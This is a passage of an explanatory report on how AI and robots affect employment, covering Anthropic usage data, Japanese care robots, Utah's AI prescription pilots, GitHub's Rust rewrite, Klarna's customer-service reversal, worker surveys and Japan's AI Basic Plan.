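| Automation | Feedback loop | The user asks for an edited email, then asks for a more casual tone |
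| Augmentation | Task iteration | The user and Claude develop a report together |
| Augmentation | Validation | The user asks Claude to check finished work |
| Augmentation | Learning | The user asks for an explanation |

Collaboration is slightly more common than delegation in Claude's chat service. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52% of conversations as augmentation (collaboration) and 45% as automation (delegation). The trade publication PPC Land reports an augmentation share of 53% for February 2026.

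Those figures leave out much of the delegated work. In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) compares its chat and Cowork products with Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming. Claude's autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work within the same kinds of task. For a blog post, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session had one user instruction.

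The labels also depend on how software divides up the work. Automation fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026 among companies and developers who connect their own software to Claude, even though the use of agents was growing. Claude Code divides a programming job into many small requests, and Anthropic's system labels each one as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in classification, so the fall is poor evidence that firms had become less interested in automation.

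Even an accurate label for a conversation doesn't show its effect on jobs. Neely gives the example of a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could query its databases themselves with AI. An executive who refines a query over a dozen messages is collaborating with Claude, so Anthropic might count the conversation as augmentation, but the analyst who would have written the query still doesn't get a job. Hiring can also fall when analysts use AI themselves. If each gets more done, like the carers who write their records faster, a firm may have no reason to fill the next vacancy.

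Anthropic's June data suggest that such cases could be common. Managers made up 23% of its survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. Their staff may once have done some of that work.

Automated and collaborative AI use are associated with different employment trends across occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels to compare occupations and found that where automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less between November 2022 and June 2026. For ages 26 to 30, the difference was 3.6 points. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties. This fits the theory that delegation replaces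 beginners while collaboration helps experienced staff, but the labels are based on the occupation that normally does a task, and the person who typed the request may have a different one.

Data from other companies support the broad pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their main comparison using an exposure score that Tomlinson and colleagues derived from conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and using four other measures of exposure. Each time, young people's employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed. Humlum and Vestergaard cite OpenAI records in which information seeking and practical guidance are among the most common uses of ChatGPT. Those categories describe what people want from a chatbot, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation.

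### Japan's industrial robots

In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito studied industrial robots, an earlier form of automation, in Japan from 1978 to 2017. Robot prices fell at different rates depending on the task the robots performed. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, for instance, carmakers gained more than makers of electrical machinery because they do more welding. The researchers used these differences to separate the effect of cheaper robots from other changes in each industry.

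Firms bought more robots and also employed more people where robot prices fell most. Higher productivity created more jobs than robots displaced, so robots and workers were complements overall. However, this result describes whole industries and regions, and an industry can employ more people while its welders lose their jobs. The result also does not hold everywhere, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American areas with greater exposure to robots lost jobs.

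Agentic AI may not repeat the Japanese pattern. A welding robot did one physical task, and the factory still needed people for inspection, maintenance, planning and sales. An AI agent can plan a job, carry it out, check the result and try again, so it may take over many tasks that would otherwise keep people employed.

Employment also depends on whether demand for the product can grow. A Japanese carmaker that cut its costs could sell more cars, including abroad, and hire people to build them. Its accounts department serves only the company, which will not want twice as many invoices if AI halves the cost of each one. An accounting firm that sells to the public could expand, but only if its clients want much more accounting.

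Robots also spread slowly because each factory had to buy, install and program them, which gave workers time to retire or retrain. A firm that already has computers can start using an AI agent within days, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling far faster than robot prices did. Japan's shortage of workers may offset some of the job losses, though a new graduate in Tokyo could be as poorly matched to the vacancies as the accounts clerk in Osaka.

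## Studies of particular workplaces in Japan and elsewhere

Cheaper industrial robots were associated with more jobs in Japanese factories, but Society 5.0 was also meant to help workplaces such as nursing homes, where the work is harder to automate. Care homes compete for scarce staff and pay them poorly. In 2017 the average care worker earned 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The health ministry expects Japan to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

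### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes. About 26% of the homes had at least one robot. The most common kind, in 15% of homes, monitored residents through bed pads or video and alerted staff when someone got up or fell. Other robots helped carers lift residents (8%), helped residents move or bathe (5%), or kept them company (3%).

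Homes with robots were larger to begin with, so the researchers used differences in subsidies between prefectures rather than comparing homes with and without robots directly. From 2015, some prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The number of robots a prefecture planned to subsidise ranged from none to more than one per home, and homes bought more robots in prefectures that planned to subsidise more. If the prefectures were otherwise alike, any difference in staffing associated with the subsidies should be due to the robots.

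Using this method, the study estimated that robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. The whole increase was in non-regular jobs, which are temporary or part-time and carry fewer benefits, while regular employment showed no clear change. Managers of homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In a direct comparison, with the same adjustments for size, residents and management, homes with robots have only 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses than homes without them, and the difference in care workers could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with trouble hiring are more eager to buy robots, which would make this comparison understate the benefit. But the subsidy method has a weakness too, because municipalities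 drew up their plans after asking nursing homes whether they meant to buy robots. If homes that were expanding asked for more robots and also hired more staff, the estimated effect of the robots would include some of that growth. The survey also does not track individual homes from year to year, so it cannot show whether staffing rose after the robots arrived.

A care home can employ more people without providing more care. If it replaces six full-time carers with twelve half-time ones, it has six more employees but provides the same number of hours. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours and accept that total staffing hours may not have changed. Their other results make this likely. The government fixes the prices of care, most homes were nearly full, and revenue grew no faster in homes with robots, so it is hard to see how a home could have paid for a quarter more staff without reducing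 the average hours each worked.

The effect on pay is uncertain for the same reason. In a 2021 version of the study, Eggleston and colleagues found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, and interpreted this as a sign of lighter work. In the 2026 version, they mention this result only in an appendix, where they conjecture that the nurses worked fewer night shifts. Nurses might welcome or resent that change, depending on how many night shifts and how much pay they gave up.

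In a companion study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston looked at the quality of care between 2020 and 2022. They found that homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, and that carers put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. But homes with mobility robots had more falls, and Lee and colleagues suspect that frail residents had trouble moving about with the robots. These are correlations, and a well-run home may both buy robots and avoid restraints.

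### When the robots need care

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan*, a book based on interviews and observation in elder care. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) summarises its central story, in which staff tried robots that were supposed to help them, found that the machines added to their workload and spoiled the most meaningful moments of the job, and eventually sent the robots back. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's explanation that "the care robots themselves required care". Carers had to move, clean and start up the robots, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them in use and put them away afterwards.

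Wright and the economists can both be right, partly because they studied different machines. A companion robot needs someone to fetch it, run the session and watch the residents, whereas a bed sensor stays in place and needs attention mainly when it raises an alarm. Sensors were about five times as common as companion robots in the 2017 survey, so the average effect mostly reflects machines that require little work from staff.

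The survey probably also missed failures like the one Wright watched happen, because the researchers would have counted a home that tried a robot and returned it as a home without one.

A care home may hire more part-timers because its robots need people to operate them, so employment can rise even as carers take on extra work. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which robots created maintenance work and required staff to mediate between the machine and the resident. The improvement in retention suggests that this was not the usual experience in 2017. However, a manager who wants to know whether a robot saves labour would learn more from timing a night shift with and without it than from counting employees.

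### An AI for taxi drivers

A simpler tool gave clearer results. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues studied an AI that predicts where people will want taxis and suggests a route through those streets to drivers without passengers. The driver still drives and can ignore the suggestion.

In a preliminary 2021 version of their paper, Kanazawa and colleagues estimated that the AI cut the time drivers spent looking for a customer by 5% on average. Only less skilled drivers gained, presumably because skilled drivers already knew where to look, and this narrowed the productivity gap between the two groups by 14%. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, the AI levelled expertise, though not by much. For example, if a skilled driver takes 10 minutes to find a customer and a less skilled one takes 15, closing 14% of the gap saves the less skilled driver about 40 seconds.

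Many of the drivers who could have gained most did not use the app, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap*. The researchers think these drivers may have been reluctant to adopt new technology. Kawaguchi adds that once software can forecast demand, employers may recruit for other qualities, such as how well a driver deals with people. That would help some applicants at the expense of drivers whose main strength is knowing the city.

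The study does not show whether drivers as a group gained. A driver who reaches a waiting passenger sooner may have taken a fare from another driver. If every driver in a city followed the same forecast, passengers would wait less, but drivers' total earnings would rise only if more people took taxis because of the shorter waits.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

The Japanese carers and drivers could overrule the machine or leave it unused, whereas Utah is testing an AI system that, after a trial period, can act without a person's approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the system, made by the company Nolla Health, which writes first prescriptions for acne. It examines photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, then picks from a set of preapproved treatments. It can prescribe only treatments applied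 to the skin and does not handle severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

Supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews the issued prescriptions daily. This second stage covers another 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but ends at the 500th patient overall according to Becker's Hospital Review, which published Bruce's article. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

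These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. When reviewers find no serious errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of cases, which is 3% for 100 patients and 0.5% for 600. Weekly sampling detects rare errors even less reliably. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them is dangerous and the doctor looks at 50, the doctor has a 5% chance of seeing the dangerous one.

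This may be a reasonable risk for mild acne, since a poorly chosen cream will usually do little damage before someone notices, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for a heart drug.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. But over-reliance may have raised that figure if the clinicians saw the AI's answer first. Agreement rates from an older Utah pilot are also hard to interpret. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the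 AI recommended, and at least one of two reviewers approved 97%. The sample was small, and these figures would be more informative alongside the rate at which doctors agree with one another's renewals.

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended that officials suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) points out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal at that stage, and calls each such agreement "a controlled test". Because the test has no control group, it can show whether doctors object to what the AI does, but not whether patients end up healthier than they would have with an ordinary appointment or none.

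### Software that nobody read in full

A doctor could read all of Nolla's prescriptions if Utah required it, but GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, recently put into service far more AI-written code than one person could comfortably check. It moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from the programming language TypeScript to Rust, partly so that the software could run inside other programs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led most of the work. He says the AI cost about $120,000 and the project took about three weeks of his own time, and he estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

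GitHub's advertising credited the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust to "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, finds this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. He also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed 2,000 hours to read them, roughly a working year, which would have cancelled much of the saving.

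The team relied instead on how it organised the work. It replaced one component at a time while the product stayed in use, and shipped 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes, which went through automated tests and human review. The team could also use the old program as a specification and compare the new program's behaviour with it, which a company designing a new product cannot do. This comparison is weakest where the old program did something useful that nobody had written down or tested, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss this kind of behaviour.

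Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. The likely alternative was to keep the old program, so the case does not show that agents eliminated a year or two of a team's work. Programmers lose work when a company uses the same method on a project it would otherwise have paid them to do.

### A hobby that AI took over

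Volunteers who rebuild the source code of old video games do a similar job for pleasure. They try to write code that reproduces the finished game. This used to take a team years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that AI agents suit this work well because software can check each attempt against the original. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site devoted to these projects, announced that it would close. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work.

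Hobbyists with AI can rebuild more games in less time, which is a success in terms of output, but the volunteers had wanted more than the finished code. People join such projects for the puzzle, the company and the respect of others who know how hard the work is. When an AI agent delivers the answer, they no longer have a reason to meet. Because none of them lost wages, payroll and tax records would not show this loss. Society 5.0 is meant to bring well-being as well as growth, but here output rose while the volunteers' well-being fell.

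### Klarna's partial reversal

Some employers have taken back part of the work they gave to AI. The best known is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as before and that the average enquiry took under two minutes instead of eleven.

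In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The new recruits would work remotely and log on when they chose, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber's.

Klarna's AI went on handling most of the chats, and the company did not restore the old jobs. Outsourcing firms had employed many of the agents whose work the AI took over, so much of the loss fell on people who were not counted among Klarna's own staff. The new work was more flexible and probably less secure, as in the Japanese nursing homes. News reports of rehiring can therefore be accurate even if none of the people who lost work got it back.

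Klarna's early figures may have been accurate, but its managers judged the change on the measures that were available first. Speed and average satisfaction are easy to measure within a month, while a customer with a complicated dispute may take much longer to give up on a company.

### What a single case can prove

One workplace can disprove a sweeping claim, but it doesn't show what usually happens. GitHub's rewrite shows that agents can handle more than small programming jobs, and Wright's care home shows that a care robot doesn't always save labour.

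Published cases are also unrepresentative. GitHub sells the agents it used, so it had good reason to describe a success at length, while a firm whose rewrite failed would probably keep quiet. Reporters cover reversals but not a company that replaces twenty clerks without trouble. Counting either kind of story is therefore a poor way to estimate how many firms have gained from AI or regretted it.

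Even a well-documented case cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Klarna might have needed more staff in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the AI's quality. The study of 857 nursing homes handles this problem best because it compares many similar workplaces, but it describes the simple robots of 2017. Eggleston and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis for 2018 but could not, because subsidies had spread to so many prefectures that there was too little difference between them to compare.

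### Challenges for organisations

The cases differ in who benefited and in who had the last word. Where nobody studied a question, the table leaves it open.

| Case | Who gained | Who lost work | Who decided | Who answered for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home robots | Non-regular staff; residents, on some measures | No net loss of jobs found; hours unknown | Managers bought the robots, with public subsidies | Not studied |
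| Taxi AI | Less skilled drivers | No job losses reported | The driver | The driver, in wasted time |
| Nolla Health in Utah | Patients who want quick, cheap treatment; the company | Nobody so far | A doctor at first, then the AI | Legally unsettled |
| GitHub's rewrite | GitHub and its users | Nobody identified | Toub and the reviewers | GitHub, to its customers |
| decomp.dev | People who wanted the rebuilt code | Volunteers, unpaid | Individual hobbyists | Unclear |
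| Klarna | The company, through lower costs | Customer-service agents, many at outsourcing firms | Senior managers | The company; customers bore the poor service |

An organisation first has to decide how much to delegate to AI and when a person should take over. A third Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, sets unusually specific limits. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI may renew a prescription but not start one or change a dose. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a clinician. Klarna later had to restore the option to ask for a person. The Nolla pilot's stages are less convincing, because the published schedule moves from one stage to the next based only on the number of patients. Also requiring a run of cases without serious errors would tie the AI's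 autonomy to its performance.

Supervisors need enough skill to notice when the AI is wrong, and evidence from doctors and programmers suggests that some could lose that skill or never acquire it. The risk grows as they review less of the AI's work. A doctor who approves 100 acne prescriptions keeps making clinical judgements, but one who glances at a weekly sample makes very few. Utah can draw on doctors who see patients elsewhere, but a company that delegates all of its work of one kind to AI has no such practitioners to call on.

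Toub could direct the agents at GitHub because he had decades of experience writing software by hand. A company that gives such projects to one veteran and a group of agents saves the cost of a team, but junior engineers then lose a chance to gain that experience. One remedy is to have a junior engineer rewrite a component without help and then compare the result with the agent's. This is slower, so it will happen only if managers budget for training as part of the project. The taxi AI raises a milder version of the problem. It helps weak drivers immediately, but the study does not show whether they learn the city better or just follow the route.

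The gains do not reach workers automatically either. A taxi driver paid by the fare earns more when the AI finds customers sooner. A carer on a fixed hourly wage benefits from a more efficient night shift only if the care home raises pay, shortens hours or makes the work easier. Japanese care homes have little money to share because the government sets their prices, so lighter work may be the main benefit they can offer, provided managers do not use the time saved to give each carer more residents. Klarna had more freedom to share its savings, but the agents at its outsourcing firms were in no position to ask for a share.

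Responsibility is hardest to assign when no person approved the particular decision that went wrong. The state has agreed not to take certain enforcement action over Legion's use of AI, but patients who are harmed keep their full right to sue. The agreement leaves a court to decide whether the company, the doctor who reviewed a sample, or both are at fault. The role of federal law is also uncertain. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the state's refill programme. But the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and questioned whether Nolla's system needs federal approval as a medical device.

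A firm can partly settle who is responsible for delegated tasks in advance by naming one person to answer for each task and giving that person the time to check it and the power to stop it. A doctor with ten minutes a week to check a thousand prescriptions could not honestly vouch for them, even after signing for them.

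## Surveys of workers and the public

Managers usually choose which AI a workplace buys, but their staff may want something quite different. Researchers can survey workers to learn what they want, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

The most detailed survey comes from Stanford University. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and two online work platforms and asked them to rate computer-based tasks from their own occupations, 844 in all.

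Shao and colleagues told workers to suppose that an AI could do a whole task, then asked "how much do you want it to do it for you?" Workers answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) through 3 (moderately) to 5 (entirely), after considering how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, which the researchers count as a positive attitude. Averages were rarely extreme, with 7% of tasks at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less. The 46.1% figure also depends on the researchers' cutoff, because someone who answers "moderately" does want some automation.

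Workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, the average rating was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

Among answers that rated the desire for automation at 3 or higher, the most common reason, given in 69%, was to free time for more valuable work. But managers usually decide how that time is used, and they may cut jobs instead. Workers' stated wish for automation is therefore poor evidence that it will make them better off.

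### Where workers and experts disagree

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners what AI could do at the time. Combining the two sets of ratings gives four zones.

| | Experts think AI can do the task | Experts think AI cannot do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| Workers do not | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

Workers' desire for automation was only weakly correlated with AI's abilities (0.17). The researchers also matched the tasks to companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and 41% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers did not want automation, which the researchers call a mismatch. However, these companies were spread fairly evenly over the four zones, and so seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than acted against them. This is unsurprising if the companies sell to employers.

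A second question measured human involvement on a five-level scale. At H1 the AI does the task alone, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI needs a person continuously. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the remaining tasks, about a quarter. Experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents. Workers most often chose H3 in 47 of the 104 occupations.

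Shao and colleagues asked workers to judge how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but they interpret these answers as the level of involvement workers want. A proofreader who answers "considerable" may want to keep the work or may doubt the software. H3 was also the middle option, which people without a strong view often choose. The researchers define H3 as a partnership that outperforms either partner alone, but experiments have found this much less often than the answers might suggest.

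In the interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% distrusted the AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. As AI improves, workers may accept less involvement if distrust is their only objection, but perhaps not if they value having a say in the work itself.

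The experts' ratings are uncertain too. Agreement among them was only 0.51 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rated only mathematicians and aerospace engineers mostly at H5, and the rating for mathematicians already looks dated.

### Fear of losing a job

About 6% of workers in the Stanford survey (23% of 28%) raised the fear of replacement unprompted. Direct questions produce much higher figures. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed Americans from a panel designed to represent the population, according to Fortune (2026). SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reports the main result. Three other polls covered American adults in general: one in May (CBS News, 2026) and two in June (Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

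| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, as reported by SAN | 23,717 employed adults | Whether AI or automation is likely to eliminate their own job within five years | 18% say it is likely |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Adults | Whether AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | 53% are worried |
| CBS News | 2,064 adults | Whether AI will increase, decrease or not affect the number of US jobs | 65% decrease, 18% increase |
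| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% fewer, 5% more |

These results are compatible because the same person may feel their own job is safe for five years, worry about a partner's job and expect fewer jobs overall in twenty years. People can also worry that something could happen without thinking it likely. Optimists are more than three times as common in the CBS poll as in Pew's, perhaps partly because Pew let people say they were unsure, and 14% did. A politician could truthfully say that half of Americans fear for their household's jobs, or that fewer than one worker in five expects to lose their own job.

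The wording of a question can also make people more likely to agree. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agree with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Some might have given a lower figure if asked for their own estimate.

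Payroll records suggest that AI affects hiring before it leads to dismissals, but surveys of employees leave out people who can't find a first job. Pew's sample includes them. Among its respondents under 30, 73% expect fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

Using AI does not necessarily calm these fears. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analysed four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026. In most waves, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think their job was very likely to disappear. This may be because they have seen what AI can do, but they also tend to work in jobs more exposed to it.

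Makridis found a weaker link between frequent use and fear among workers who felt their employer cared about their wellbeing. Gallup questioned the same people repeatedly, so lasting differences in temperament cannot explain this result. But an employer that announces job cuts may make its staff feel both neglected and afraid. A kind manager might also reduce fear without making anyone's job safer.

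Fear of losing a job could be harmful even if it was mistaken. When workers came to think they might lose their job, their engagement at work was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they had no such concern, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

### Use without trust

People also use AI without approving of it. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults found that 49% used chatbots, but 40% thought AI would harm society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). About two-thirds did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. Employers therefore learn little about whether staff trust or welcome AI by counting how often they open a chatbot.

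Americans have become more worried as AI has spread. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

Americans are unusually anxious about AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reported that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

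### Are Japanese people unusually at ease with AI?

The evidence on AI gives little support to Japanese people's reputation for being comfortable with robots and AI. The communications ministry's *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), a white paper on information and communications, includes a survey from January and February 2026 that compares Japan with three other countries. According to the ministry's summary, 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries answered online. Respondents could choose more than one answer to a question about what generative AI was to them.

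| Generative AI is a ... | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine or tool | 38.3% | 46.0% | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| Secretary or assistant | 21.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| Counsellor | 12.9% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Friend | 10.9% | 25.3% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| Family member | 6.2% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 22.1% |

Japanese respondents were the least likely to call AI a friend or family member, and less likely than people elsewhere to feel they could share their emotions with it. The ministry suggests that people may feel closer to AI as they use it more, but use cannot be the whole explanation, because 75.6% of both Americans and Germans had used generative AI and they saw it very differently.

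In Japan, 58.8% of survey respondents had used generative AI, up from 26.7% a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from including people aged 15 to 19 for the first time, but the figure among those aged 20 and over still almost doubled, to 52.2%. Among people who had never used a text generator, 42.4% said they had no need for one and 38.8% said they did not know how to use it. These answers suggest that non-users are more unfamiliar with the technology than hostile to it.

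The online panel probably overstates use, at least among the young. It found that 91.7% of people aged 15 to 19 had used generative AI. In a government survey of children from November and December 2025, the figure was only 46.2% for high school students who use the internet, according to Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026). The age groups differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a rate twice as high. People who sign up to answer questions online may be keener on new technology. The panel also had nobody over 69, so it excluded many of the people Society 5.0 is meant to help.

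Other surveys conflict on how Japanese people feel about AI. The science journalist Koiwai (小岩井, 2026) cites a nine-country survey in which 59.3% of Japanese people did not trust AI. China had the next-highest share, at 35.4%. Koiwai also describes a February 2026 Cabinet Office survey of 1,442 Japanese users of generative AI, in which 57% said it had improved their lives and 1.5% said it had made them worse. The second survey left out people who avoid AI, some of whom may do so because they distrust it. Even among the users surveyed, about six in ten worried that AI would weaken people's thinking and judgement.

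Ipsos's 32-country survey found more expectation than anxiety about AI in Japan, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). This does not make Japan exceptional, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned, at 16%, among the 25 countries Pew surveyed.

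In the white paper's survey, 40% of Japanese respondents agreed at least somewhat that AI would replace them and they would lose their jobs, up from 35% a year earlier. This figure is not comparable with Gallup's 18%, because the Japanese question had no five-year limit and asked for agreement with a statement. More people, 64%, expected to leave simple or inefficient work to AI, and almost as many thought they would have to learn new skills.

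None of these surveys measures comfort with robots, which may differ from comfort with chatbots. Japan's many industrial robots are weak evidence that people there are comfortable with robots, since factories buy them to raise output. Wright watched care workers send back their robots, for which they had no special fondness.

### Young people and AI companions

The vision of Society 5.0 includes robots that provide conversation as well as care, and many young people already use AI for company. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those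 who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

About 35% of young people in Japan used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. In the white paper's survey of all ages, however, daily use was more common among Americans than Japanese. Claims about national attitudes can therefore depend on which age groups researchers surveyed.

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers say their findings cannot show why. Lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody to talk to, or time spent with a chatbot may leave less time for friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both.

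The meaning of "companion" is also uncertain. One teenager may think of a character she talks to every night, and another of a chatbot he consulted after an argument. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. The researchers warn against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friendships, because people may expect different things from a chatbot.

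Asking users whether a companion helps would not settle its effect on loneliness either, because a habit may bring temporary relief without reducing the loneliness that prompts it. In the same study, young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often.

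A better test would give AI companions to randomly chosen volunteers and follow them and a comparison group for months. It would also need older participants. A student disappointed by a chatbot can usually find other company, but this may be much harder for an 82-year-old who lives alone.

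## Public policy: what governments and economists propose

Many people in Japan expect AI to replace them at work. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) sets out how the government intends to respond and what else it wants from AI. The Cabinet had adopted the first plan less than seven months earlier, but agentic AI had since begun to run whole operations in business, government and research. The government now expects to revise the plan about once a year.

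### A society where humans and AI collaborate

The plan has four aims: to use AI widely, to develop it in Japan, to make it trustworthy, and to build "a society where humans and AI collaborate". The English translation does not use the term "Society 5.0", but the last aim is close to it. People would solve problems with AI and keep the responsibility for decisions. A footnote describes three forms this responsibility could take:

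- **Human in the loop:** people take part directly while the AI carries out a task.
- **Human on the loop:** people design and monitor the whole process, and the AI carries out the tasks.
- **Human in the lead:** people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in making decisions and creating value.

In a nursing home, a nurse who approves each of the software's recommendations is in the loop. She is on the loop if she sets the rules for its alarms and checks the results each week, and in the lead if she decides what a resident needs and uses the software to meet that need.

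The Government of Japan lists human in the loop, human on the loop and human in the lead as concepts "currently being discussed" and does not assign any of them to particular decisions. They also overlap, because the first two describe a person's place in the process and the third describes who has the initiative. A nurse who can only choose from the software's list is in the loop but not in the lead. A manager who sets the goals for an AI that works alone could be both on the loop and in the lead. An employer could therefore adopt any of the three labels without showing that people change the outcome.

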